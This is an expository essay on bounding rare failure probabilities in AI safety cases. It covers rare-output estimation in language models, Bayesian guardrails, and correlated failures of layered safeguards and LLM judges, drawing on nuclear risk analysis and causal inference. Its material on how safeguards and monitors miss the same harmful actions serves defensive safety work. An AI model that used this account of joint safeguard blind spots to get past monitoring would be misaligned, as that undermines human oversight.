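The relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about 1.8 in a million. Observing 5,695 samples without an event would show only that the probability was below about 530 in a million. The method outperformed all the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. For small enough probabilities, no method was clearly better than guessing zero.

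One alternative used samples to fit a Gaussian to the inputs to the last step. It did worse, and most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. An approximation can therefore be good in the middle of a distribution but poor in the tail.

The 30% figure is an average measured over many random networks, so the error for any one network could be larger. The theorem also concerns the squared error averaged over networks, so it doesn't give a worst-case bound. It contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a number that the company could compare with its threshold either.

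The theorem also assumes independent random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the proof does not strictly cover the ReLU networks in the main experiments, although Wu and colleagues expect they can extend it.

The assumption of random weights is the most serious obstacle for AI safety, because training adjusts a network's weights for particular tasks. Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. They suggest treating a trained network as a structured part plus a random part, and think that finding the structure would probably require access to the network's training history. They have not yet shown how to do this. They also use Gaussian inputs, while a language model's inputs are text that people wrote for a purpose.

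### Rare outputs of trained language models

An earlier paper from the same organisation, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), studied trained networks, but its methods have no useful error bound. Wu and Hilton used three small language models with one, two and four layers. They specified how to generate random inputs, then estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular one. The true probabilities were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

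Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is common, and corrects for the change. Suppose one input causes the output, and its probability is 1 in a billion originally and 1 in 1,000 in the new distribution. About 65 of the 65,000 draws will produce that input, and each counts as a millionth of a success, so the estimate is about 1 in a billion. The estimate is correct on average over many runs. But if a single run misses inputs that cause the output, it can give zero or a figure that is much too low, and the error can't be detected from the result.

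Their second approach, which doesn't have to find such an input, splits the model's internal state on each sample into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. About 65,000 samples could then supply 4.3 billion artificial ones. However, lack of correlation doesn't guarantee independence. The invented company makes the same kind of assumption when it multiplies its three failure rates.

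Importance sampling did better in the experiments, but Wu and Hilton are still interested in the second approach because searching for inputs can be hopeless in principle. For instance, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can still estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

They also suggest handling changes between testing and use by choosing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive. If no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in real use as in this wide distribution, the company would need a failure probability below 1 in 100 million under the wide distribution. They studied probabilities that small, but only for single output tokens and for inputs whose tokens are independent. They point out that a dangerous single token would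 be easy to filter out, and that the harms people worry about probably involve long outputs or actions in the world.

Later work still relies on assumptions, but different ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the independence assumption mainly leads to estimates that are too high for rare events. They instead estimate the probability in a series of easier steps. If an event requires a score to pass six levels, and a tenth of the remaining cases pass each level, its probability is 1 in a million. They generate the cases at each level by fitting a distribution to the model's internal states, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well that distribution fits.

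Their method was usually more accurate when they penalised errors in both directions about equally. The older method could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. That tendency is useful for a safety case, but experiments on small models do not prove that the estimate is conservative.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a particular query. The method alters the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to estimate the probability for the original model. A bound for a whole service would also need to account for the queries that people will send.

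*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses that second problem by extrapolation. The method scores each test query by how likely it is to get a harmful answer. It then fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rarity, and extends the line to the number of queries expected in real use. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) implies that the tail is close to such a line. But according to the paper, a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, so the result is a forecast rather than a proved bound.

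### Bounds from a set of theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the probability that an action will cause harm, so that a guardrail could block the action if the bound is too high. They consider a set of theories about the world and assume that one is right, though nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm under any of these theories is then at least as high as the true probability.

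One very pessimistic theory could make this bound useless, so the method removes theories that fit the data badly. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the data update to a posterior probability. Because the data come from the true theory, the chance that its posterior ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ.

The guardrail therefore keeps every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is then a valid upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, even if the data are not independent.

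Suppose two theories about the invented service have equal priors. In one, the safeguards fail independently and 1 attempt in a million succeeds, while in the other they share a weakness and 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Under both theories, each safeguard tested by itself would let through 1 attempt in 100, so the company's existing tests can't distinguish between them. The bound stays at 1 in 1,000, or 10 successes a year.

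Testing all three safeguards together would help. For 95% confidence, α has to be just under 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and about 3,700 clean trials would be enough to remove the second theory. The bound would then be 1 in a million.

This is far fewer than the 300,000 trials that sampling alone requires, because the company has assumed that the success rate can take only two values. 3,700 clean trials would do little to rule out a third theory with a rate of 1 in 50,000, and including it would put the bound at twice the threshold. If the company left this theory out, the guardrail's bound would be 1 in a million even if the theory were true.

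The proof requires the true theory to be in the set, with a prior above zero. To choose α, the analyst also needs a lower limit on that prior, although nobody knows which theory is true. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a second result that uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. It holds after enough observations, but the proof does not give that number.

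The guardrails were tested on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was large and an action's true probability of harm was 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated that probability.

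Real problems have far too many theories to list, so Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the posteriors with neural networks. They leave open how to correct the bound for errors in that approximation.

### Proofs relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves a guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification or a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Either guarantee holds relative to the world model, which is supposed to include every future effect that matters to the specification.

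The main objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. One of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, an accurate world model must be possible. But an AI's ability to predict the world does not give its developers a model they can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with models of human behaviour, where more accurate models may be harder to interpret. They suggest letting the model allow a whole set of human behaviours and proving safety for each of them. For the invented service, that could mean assuming that attackers might send any request. Developers would not have to predict what attackers will do, but the proof would be much harder.

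They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model, since other people can look for mistakes in it. But making an assumption explicit doesn't limit the harm if it is false. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

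They also reply that the world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each of the service's 10,000 yearly attempts counts as a step and ε is 1 in 100,000, the probability of a year without a success is at least 0.905, which is almost exactly what the company's threshold allows. So even with a perfect proof, the company would need evidence that its world model is wrong no more than once in 100,000 attempts. Getting that evidence by testing would again take about 300,000 clean trials, drawn from the same distribution as real use.

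## Can a small omission cause a large error?

An omission can affect very few cases and still account for almost all of the risk. If 1 in 1,000 attempts on the invented service exploits a weakness that all three safeguards share, about 10 attempts succeed each year. That is 1,000 times the company's estimate of 0.01 and 100 times its threshold of 0.1.

Tested alone, each safeguard would still let through 10 attempts in 1,000. Of these, 1 would get through because of the shared weakness and 9 because of weaknesses specific to that safeguard. If the failures from specific weaknesses are independent across safeguards, they add less than 0.01 successful attempts a year.

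Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause defeats several safeguards at once. They often describe it with a beta factor, the share of one safeguard's failures in which a common cause defeats the others too, which is 10% here. The risk would stay below the threshold only if the shared weakness affected no more than about 9 attempts in a million, a beta factor of about 0.09%. So the company would need evidence that more than 999 in every 1,000 failures of a safeguard have causes that don't also defeat the other two.

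### Bounds that do not assume independence

An attempt succeeds only if it gets past all three safeguards, so the joint failure rate can't be higher than the lowest failure rate of any single safeguard. In the example, that is 1 in 100, or 100 successes a year. This bound holds however the safeguards depend on each other, but it is 1,000 times the threshold. It could support the safety claim only if one safeguard let through at most 1 attempt in 100,000, and then the other two wouldn't be needed to support it.

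Testing the safeguards in pairs can miss a dependence among all three. Suppose the company shows that every pair is exactly independent, so that any two safeguards together let through 1 attempt in 10,000. The same attempts could still get past every pair. All three safeguards would then fail together on 1 attempt in 10,000, which gives 1 success a year, ten times the threshold.

Multiplying failure probabilities gives much lower risk estimates. In an illustration in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a set of safety techniques has a 1 in 10 billion chance of failing together, assuming their failures are independent.

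### Attempts that are hard for every safeguard

Safeguards can fail together without sharing a flaw. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs that separate teams write for the same task. They started from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of this:

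average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the result of multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. So with inputs of varying difficulty, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate. One program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program failed too.

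Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A random program fails with probability 0.0058, and multiplying that by itself gives 0.0000336 as the probability that two programs both fail. The correct figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, so adding a second program reduces the failure probability by only about a third.

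The same thing can happen to the invented service. Suppose 1% of attempts are hard, and each safeguard lets through 20% of these and about 0.8% of the rest. Each safeguard still lets through 1 attempt in 100 overall, and the safeguards fail independently on any given attempt. But all three fail on about 80 attempts in a million, which gives 0.8 successful attempts a year. That is 80 times the company's estimate and eight times its threshold.

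The attempts that are hard to stop may differ between safeguards. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own θ. The joint failure probability is then the product of the two averages plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative. If the filter and the monitor are each weak against a different 1% of attempts, both fail on about 96 attempts in a million, slightly fewer than the 100 expected under independence. If they are weak against the same 1%, both fail on about 465.

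If the covariance were negative, multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would give a conservative estimate. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and conclude that developers have to measure the dependence between versions.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a few kinds of fault caused most of these joint failures. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some of these systems were less reliable than some single versions. A safety case is about one particular system, so the average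 improvement is not enough to support it.

### Measured dependence between AI systems

AI safeguards show similar dependence. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that should be blocked.

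Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, and both the rules and one of the judges missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Combining two different kinds of safeguard therefore seems to work better than adding a second judge. Using a judge from a different vendor made little difference.

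Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent. The 1.3% figure comes from only seven actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%. The result might also change under attack, because nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards. The rules missed 53% of actions in a set they were not written for.

The error from multiplication grows with the number of safeguards. If a referral to a human counts as a catch, multiplying the five miss rates predicts that all five safeguards will miss about 3.6 actions in a million. They all missed 2 of the 560 actions, which is about 1,000 times the predicted rate. Two events are few, but even the lower end of the 95% interval is more than 100 times the prediction. The invented company makes the same kind of calculation, and the error here is about as large as in the example of the shared weakness.

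It is unclear how much of this dependence comes from actions that are hard for every judge. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on the measure of difficulty and the definition of a miss. The cause doesn't change the risk estimate, but it affects the remedy, because a developer can fix a flaw the judges share more easily than make hard actions easier to judge.

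Other studies compare the answers of general-purpose models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If this also holds for safeguards, improving each one would reduce the joint failure rate by less than multiplying their individual failure rates suggests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar result for code, from a study of twelve models and 224 problems by Nogueira and colleagues. A vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible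 if their errors were independent.

Agreement on the same wrong answer is only indirect evidence about safeguards. A filter either allows or blocks a request, so it can miss an attack in only one way. The important quantity is how often several safeguards miss the same attack, and the results on voting and on joint misses are more direct evidence of this.

### Two historical omissions

Omissions have also caused large errors in physics, where models are often much better than in AI. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes two cases.

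In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers' model left out the reactions of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb's fuel. According to Ord and colleagues, lithium-7 supplied most of the energy. The prediction was too low by 7 to 11 megatons, about half to three quarters of the actual yield.

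The designers knew what the fuel contained, but they treated one ingredient as if it contributed nothing, and their range of 4 to 8 megatons did not allow for that mistake. Wider ranges for the model's other inputs might have widened the estimate enough to include 15 megatons, but only by luck.

The other case is Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate of the age of the Earth. He used the Earth's temperature and the way rock conducts heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The accepted age is now about 4.5 billion years, more than 100 times his upper limit. Kelvin did not include the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

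His method was very sensitive to omitting a heat source. In the simplest version, the Earth starts hot and cools from the surface, and the analyst infers its age from how fast the temperature rises with depth. The age is inversely proportional to the square of that rate. If another heat source causes half of the rise, cooling causes only the other half, and the true age is four times the calculated one. If it causes nine tenths of the rise, the true age is 100 times the calculated one.

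Some geophysicists think Kelvin's main omission was slow movement in the Earth's interior, not radioactivity. He treated the interior as solid rock that carries heat only by conduction, but this movement can bring up heat from much deeper. If they are right, adding radioactive heat to his model would have left most of the error in place. An analyst who finds one missing factor can't assume it explains the whole error.

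Ord and colleagues chose these cases because the predictions failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often omissions cause errors of this size. The cases do show that expertise and high stakes are not enough to prevent such errors.

### The dispute over structural model error

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue more generally, in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, that if a model is nonlinear, even a very small error in its equations can make its probability forecasts useless for decisions. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until it ruins a forecast.

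Their example is a population of fish in a pond, where r is the population density as a fraction of the maximum. A forecaster thinks next week's density will be 4r(1 − r), but the true equation is slightly different. Over one week, the forecast is never wrong by more than 0.005.

The forecaster doesn't know the exact starting density, so he calculates what happens to each of 1,024 possible values, which gives him a probability distribution for every later week. After two and four weeks, his distribution is fairly close to the one from the true equation. After eight weeks, the two hardly overlap, so he gives very low probabilities to the densities that will occur and high probabilities to others that won't.

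This happens because the forecaster's equation doubles a small difference every week on average. After seven doublings, an error of 0.005 becomes 0.64, which is large for a density that must be between 0 and 1. The range of starting values also spreads, but if it starts narrow enough, the forecast can still be precise when it is already wrong.

Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation with 2,048 random starting distributions. After eight weeks, the forecast agreed with the true distribution in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half it was about as misleading as in the original example.

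Shorter forecasts can also be dangerous. In a second experiment, the forecaster opens a casino and sets odds from his four-week forecasts, which look nearly right. Nine gamblers who know no more than he does follow simple rules, such as always betting on outcomes to which he gives a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times their original money. The experiment is then run from each of the 2,048 distributions, with the casino starting with a million pounds each time. Most casinos go bust within a few rounds, and none lasts beyond 40.

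The casino loses so much because its losses depend on the ratio between the true probabilities and the forecast ones. If the forecaster gives an outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the true figure is 1 in 10, the casino pays out £1,000 on a £1 bet that wins a tenth of the time. The two distributions may still look similar on a graph, because most of the area is in the likely outcomes. A safety case has the same problem, because its threshold usually concerns a rare outcome, and a small absolute error in the probability of a rare outcome can be a large relative error.

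Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to generalise from the pond. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its possible paths only a little. Mathematicians have proved that structural stability is not a general property of systems with many dimensions. Frigg and colleagues therefore want anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction to show that the model is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they have plausible arguments, but no rigorous proof, that probability forecasts generally diverge as they do in the pond.

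Winsberg and Goodwin, and later Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, have challenged this general claim, and the mathematics leaves room for doubt. If a system is not structurally stable, some small change in its equations alters the pattern of its paths. But that change might be unusual, and its effect might be too slow or too slight to matter for a particular forecast. The butterfly effect is a stronger property, because in a typical chaotic system almost any small change in the starting point grows quickly.

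Structural stability wouldn't have guaranteed that the forecaster's eight-week predictions were good either. It means that each path of the true system stays close to some path of the model, but the model's path may start from a slightly different point. In a chaotic system, a true path and a model path that start from the same point can therefore separate.

The purpose of the forecast also matters. After 16 and 32 weeks, the two distributions for the pond look alike again, because both have spread out towards the long-run pattern. Many risk estimates concern long-run frequencies, such as successes per year, not what happens in a particular week, which is a good reason not to apply the eight-week result directly to a safety case.

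But long-run frequencies can also change abruptly. Suppose next week's density is 3.82r(1 − r). The population fluctuates irregularly and keeps returning to densities between 0.2 and 0.4. If 3.82 becomes 3.83, the population settles into a three-week cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, and its density is never again between 0.2 and 0.4. The two equations differ by at most 0.0025 over one week, half the error in the original example. If the harm were a density between 0.2 and 0.4, the first model would predict it regularly, while the second would put its long-run frequency at zero.

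Small structural errors sometimes ruin a forecast and sometimes don't, and the dispute is mainly about which is typical. A safety case has to address whether they would ruin the forecast for one particular system. The developer has to argue that this system is safe, and can't do so by relying on the lack of a general proof that small errors are dangerous.

Frigg and colleagues also consider spreading probability over many models as a possible remedy. They object that nobody can define the set of all possible models, and that the models an analyst tries may not include the true one. The same objection applies to looking for the worst case over a set of nearby models. They suggest instead a casino that never treats an outcome as less likely than some minimum. With a minimum of 0.05, two gamblers still made money, and with 0.2 none did. The invented company couldn't use a minimum anywhere near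 these, because its threshold is 1 success in 100,000 attempts.

### When small omissions give small errors

For a small omission to guarantee a small error, the analyst needs a limit on how strongly the risk responds to the omitted factor. Suppose the model sets the factor to zero, its true size is at most δ, and each unit of it changes the risk by at most L. Then:

error ≤ L × δ

Someone who says "we left out only small effects" may mean only that δ is small. For the outages, δ was 2 attempts a year and each added at most 0.01 successes, so the error was at most 0.02 successes a year. Every attempt that exploits a shared weakness succeeds, so a weakness that affects 1 in a million attempts adds 0.01 successes a year, and one that affects 1 in 1,000 adds 10.

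When a calculation repeats over many steps, the analyst also needs to know what happens to an error after it enters. Suppose each step adds an error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most λ. After n steps, the total error is at most:

e × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹)

The same error per step, e = 0.005, gives very different limits on the total error depending on λ. With λ = 0.5, the total stays below 0.01 however long the calculation runs. With λ = 1, it is at most 0.04 after eight steps. In the forecaster's pond model, λ can be as high as 4, so the limit is about 0.43 after four steps and 109 after eight. A limit of 109 is useless for a number between 0 and 1.

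The analyst has to prove these limits or measure them across the whole range of the omitted factor, because a term's apparent size can be misleading. For instance, when Wu and colleagues removed two corrections from their method for random networks, its error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. Measuring the response to a very small change isn't enough either, since the response may be much stronger for larger changes.

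Error bounds for separate omissions can be added only if each bound still holds in the worst case for the other omissions. Suppose attackers find a phrasing that raises the failure rate of the trained refusals from 1% to 5%. With the other two safeguards working, this raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.05 successes a year. Outages by themselves add 0.02, so adding the two effects gives 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.1. But the refusals are the only safeguard left during an outage, so with the new phrasing the 2 attempts that arrive during outages add 0.10 instead of 0.02. The total is then 0.15, above the threshold.

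For the shared weakness, the company already knows L, because it can assume that every attempt exploiting the weakness succeeds. But it has no useful value for δ, which could be anything from zero to 1 attempt in 100.

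## What can sensitivity analysis show when no error bound is known?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how an estimate changes when its inputs or assumptions change. It can show which doubts matter for a decision and how large an error would have to be to reverse that decision. Determining whether the error is that large requires other evidence.

The simplest method changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their best estimates. If one of the invented company's safeguards lets through 4 attempts in 100 instead of 1, the risk estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.04 successes a year, which is still below the threshold of 0.1. Changing either of the other two safeguards instead has the same effect. But if all three let through 4 attempts in 100, the estimate rises to 0.64, more than six times the threshold. If the company tested only one safeguard at a time, it might wrongly conclude that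 a fourfold error in its failure rates would be harmless.

Varying one rate at a time misses this because the model multiplies the three rates, so the effect of raising one depends on the other two. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. A model that only adds its inputs has no interactions, so the effects of separate changes add up to the effect of making them all at once.

### Global sensitivity analysis

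Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, runs the model many times on random draws, and works out how much of the variance in the results comes from each input. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are a common way to do this. Let Y be the model's result, Xᵢ one input and X₋ᵢ all the others. If the inputs are independent, the two main indices are:

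first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the value of Xᵢ. The total index is the share that would remain if the analyst learned every input except Xᵢ. The gap between them comes from interactions that involve Xᵢ. Without interactions, the two are equal and the first-order indices add up to 1.

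Suppose the company thinks that each safeguard's failure rate is 4 in 100 with probability 1/5 and 1 in 400 with probability 4/5, so the average is still 1 in 100. Each first-order index is then about 0.07, and each total index is about 0.71. The first-order indices add up to only 0.20, so interactions produce about 80% of the variance. An analyst who calculated only first-order indices could easily think that none of the safeguards mattered much. The risk exceeds the threshold only when all three rates are 4 in 100, which has a probability of 1 in 125.

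That figure assumes that the company's doubts about the three rates are independent, but they may not be. If it tested every safeguard with the same set of attacks, and those attacks were too easy, all three measured rates are too low. In the extreme case, the rates are either all high or all low. The average risk then rises from 0.01 to about 0.128 successes a year, which is above the threshold, even though the average of each rate hasn't changed and the safeguards still fail independently on any attempt. Drouin and colleagues call this dependence between the doubts the state-of-knowledge correlation. They warn that analysts who ignore it can underestimate both the average risk and the uncertainty around it.

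Varying many inputs together can reveal a risk that a point estimate misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had estimated the consequences of a long loss of electrical power at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and had tested some assumptions individually. Its point estimate for the risk of early deaths from radiation was zero. In *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis*, Mattie, Bixler and colleagues (2014) varied 21 inputs to the accident model and 350 inputs to the consequence model. In 11% of the 865 runs, the risk of early death within 1.3 miles of the plant was above zero, though still minute.

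The study also found that the chemical form of radioactive caesium can raise or lower the amount released, depending on how the accident develops. The analysts had expected more caesium to escape if it took the form of caesium hydroxide. But in accidents where the reactor stayed hot and under pressure for longer, much of the hydroxide bonded permanently to steel inside the reactor, and less escaped. An analyst who varied the form in only one kind of accident would get the wrong answer for others.

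### Sensitivity studies in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators mainly want to know whether a reasonable change of assumption would change a decision. Under NUREG-1855, the analyst goes through each step of building the model, lists the assumptions for which experts have no agreed approach, and removes from the list those that don't affect the decision. An assumption counts as "key" if an alternative could raise the estimated risk to or above the acceptance guideline.

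An analyst can quickly screen an uncertain event by assuming that it is certain to happen. The factor by which this raises the risk is called the event's risk achievement worth. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, a plant has an estimated 3 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents a year, and the highest acceptable figure is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The analyst can therefore set aside doubt about any single event with a risk achievement worth of 1.7 or less. When several events depend on the same assumption, the analyst has to set all their probabilities to 1 and run the model again, because the separate factors can't be added.

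For the invented company, the limit on this factor is 10. Removing one safeguard multiplies the risk by 100, so none of the three failure rates passes the screen. The company would then look for what Drouin and colleagues call the transitional probability, the value at which the decision changes, which for one safeguard is a failure rate of 10 in 100. If no credible reading of the test results gives a rate that high, doubt about that one rate is not key.

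Analysts often multiply uncertain numbers by 2, 5 or 10. Drouin and colleagues insist that analysts justify the factor from an understanding of the issue. The choice of factor can determine whether the estimate is acceptable. Doubling all three of the company's failure rates gives 0.08 successes a year, which is acceptable, while multiplying them by 5 gives 1.25.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published the industry's companion guidance, *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008). It tells analysts to choose alternatives that have some precedent and a physical basis, and doesn't expect an exhaustive search. In its worked example, a plant's operators want to test an emergency cooling pump half as often, which is acceptable only if it adds less than 10⁻⁶ core-damage accidents a year.

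| Assumption | Added core-damage accidents per year | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| The pump fails more often between tests | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Operators more often fail to lower the reactor's pressure | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| A second pump more often fails to start | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| The operators and the second pump both fail more often | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

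The changed values are the 95th percentiles of their distributions. If the effects of the operators and the second pump were additive, the value in the last row would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. It is higher because they multiply.

The plant can still go ahead if a result is above the limit. EPRI asks the analyst to explain why the base case is still the best description of the plant, or to propose measures that reduce the risk or the uncertainty. This leaves room for judgement, but also for an applicant to argue away an inconvenient result.

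EPRI also expects the effects of combined uncertainties to partly cancel, because it believes the base model is realistic and has no significant bias. The invented company couldn't rely on this, since most of the factors it left out would increase the risk.

NRC staff consider a risk well below the guideline if it is about a tenth of the guideline or less. The invented estimate would barely qualify, but a weakness shared by all three safeguards could put the true risk far above the threshold.

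None of these studies would reveal that weakness, because they vary only what the model contains. A factor the model leaves out has no input to vary, so its Sobol index is zero however much it affects the true risk. The indices of the other inputs still account for all the variance, which can make the analysis look complete. Mattie and colleagues state that they did not treat completeness uncertainty, and EPRI's guidance does not cover it either.

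The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) describes how concentrated boric acid severely corroded the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. It uses the case to show that analysts can overlook an important way for a material to degrade if they haven't identified the full range of conditions the material is exposed to. Varying the corrosion rate within the range for the expected conditions would not help, because the actual conditions are different.

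### Tipping points

An analyst who can name an omission but not bound it can still calculate how strong it would have to be to reverse the decision. This is tipping-point analysis. What the invented company's tenfold margin means in practice depends on the source of the error:

| Possible error | Value in the model | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful attempts | 10,000 a year | 100,000 a year |
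| Failure rate of one safeguard | 1% | 10% |
| Failure rate of all three safeguards | 1% | about 2.2% |
| Attempts while only the trained refusals are working | 0 | about 9 a year |
| Attempts that succeed through a shared weakness | 0 | about 9 in a million |

The company may have good evidence that it doesn't receive 100,000 harmful attempts a year, but it has almost none about how many attempts exploit a shared weakness. It can therefore use the table to decide what to investigate, even though every row uses the same tenfold margin.

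Each tipping point assumes that the rest of the model is right. If there are 50,000 attempts a year and one safeguard fails 3% of the time, both errors are well short of their tipping points, but together they raise the risk to 0.15 successes a year.

### Measures from causal inference

Researchers who study cause and effect without randomised experiments have developed tipping-point analysis much further. Their main worry is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both who receives a treatment and what happens to them. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) traces methods for calculating how strong a confounder must be to change a study's conclusion back to work by Cornfield and colleagues in 1959.

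One such measure is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) groups it with other measures of the weakest confounder that could overturn a result. If an outcome is R times as common in one group as in another, with R above 1:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

Suppose the company uses its monitor on only some accounts, and harmful successes are twice as common on the others (R = 2). The monitor may be working, or skilled attackers may prefer unmonitored accounts. The E-value is about 3.4, so skill can't explain the whole difference if skilled attackers are less than 3.4 times as common among the unmonitored accounts and less than 3.4 times as successful as other attackers. If one of these ratios is below 3.4, skill can explain the whole difference only if the other is above 3.4.

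A confounder that reaches the E-value doesn't necessarily explain the result. Suppose skilled attackers hold 10% of the unmonitored accounts and 3% of the monitored ones, and succeed 3.4 times as often as others. Skill would then make successes only about 16% more common on unmonitored accounts, far less than the observed doubling. The E-value is calculated for the worst case, in which every unmonitored account belongs to a skilled attacker.

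Cinelli and Hazlett developed a similar measure for linear regression, which estimates the effect of a treatment while adjusting for other variables. They start from a simple formula for the error caused by a missing variable:

bias = (how much the outcome changes with the missing variable) × (how much the missing variable differs with the treatment)

A missing variable does no damage if either factor is zero. Cinelli and Hazlett measure both on a common scale, called partial R²: the share of the remaining variation that the missing variable explains. Their robustness value is the share a confounder would have to explain, of both the treatment and the outcome, to reduce the estimated effect to zero. It depends only on the regression's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients).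 With f² = t²/(degrees of freedom):

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For a t-value of 4 and 784 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is about 13%. A confounder that explains less than 13% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome can't eliminate the effect. Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case, in which the confounder explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. Such a confounder would have to explain only 2% of the remaining variation in the treatment to eliminate the effect.

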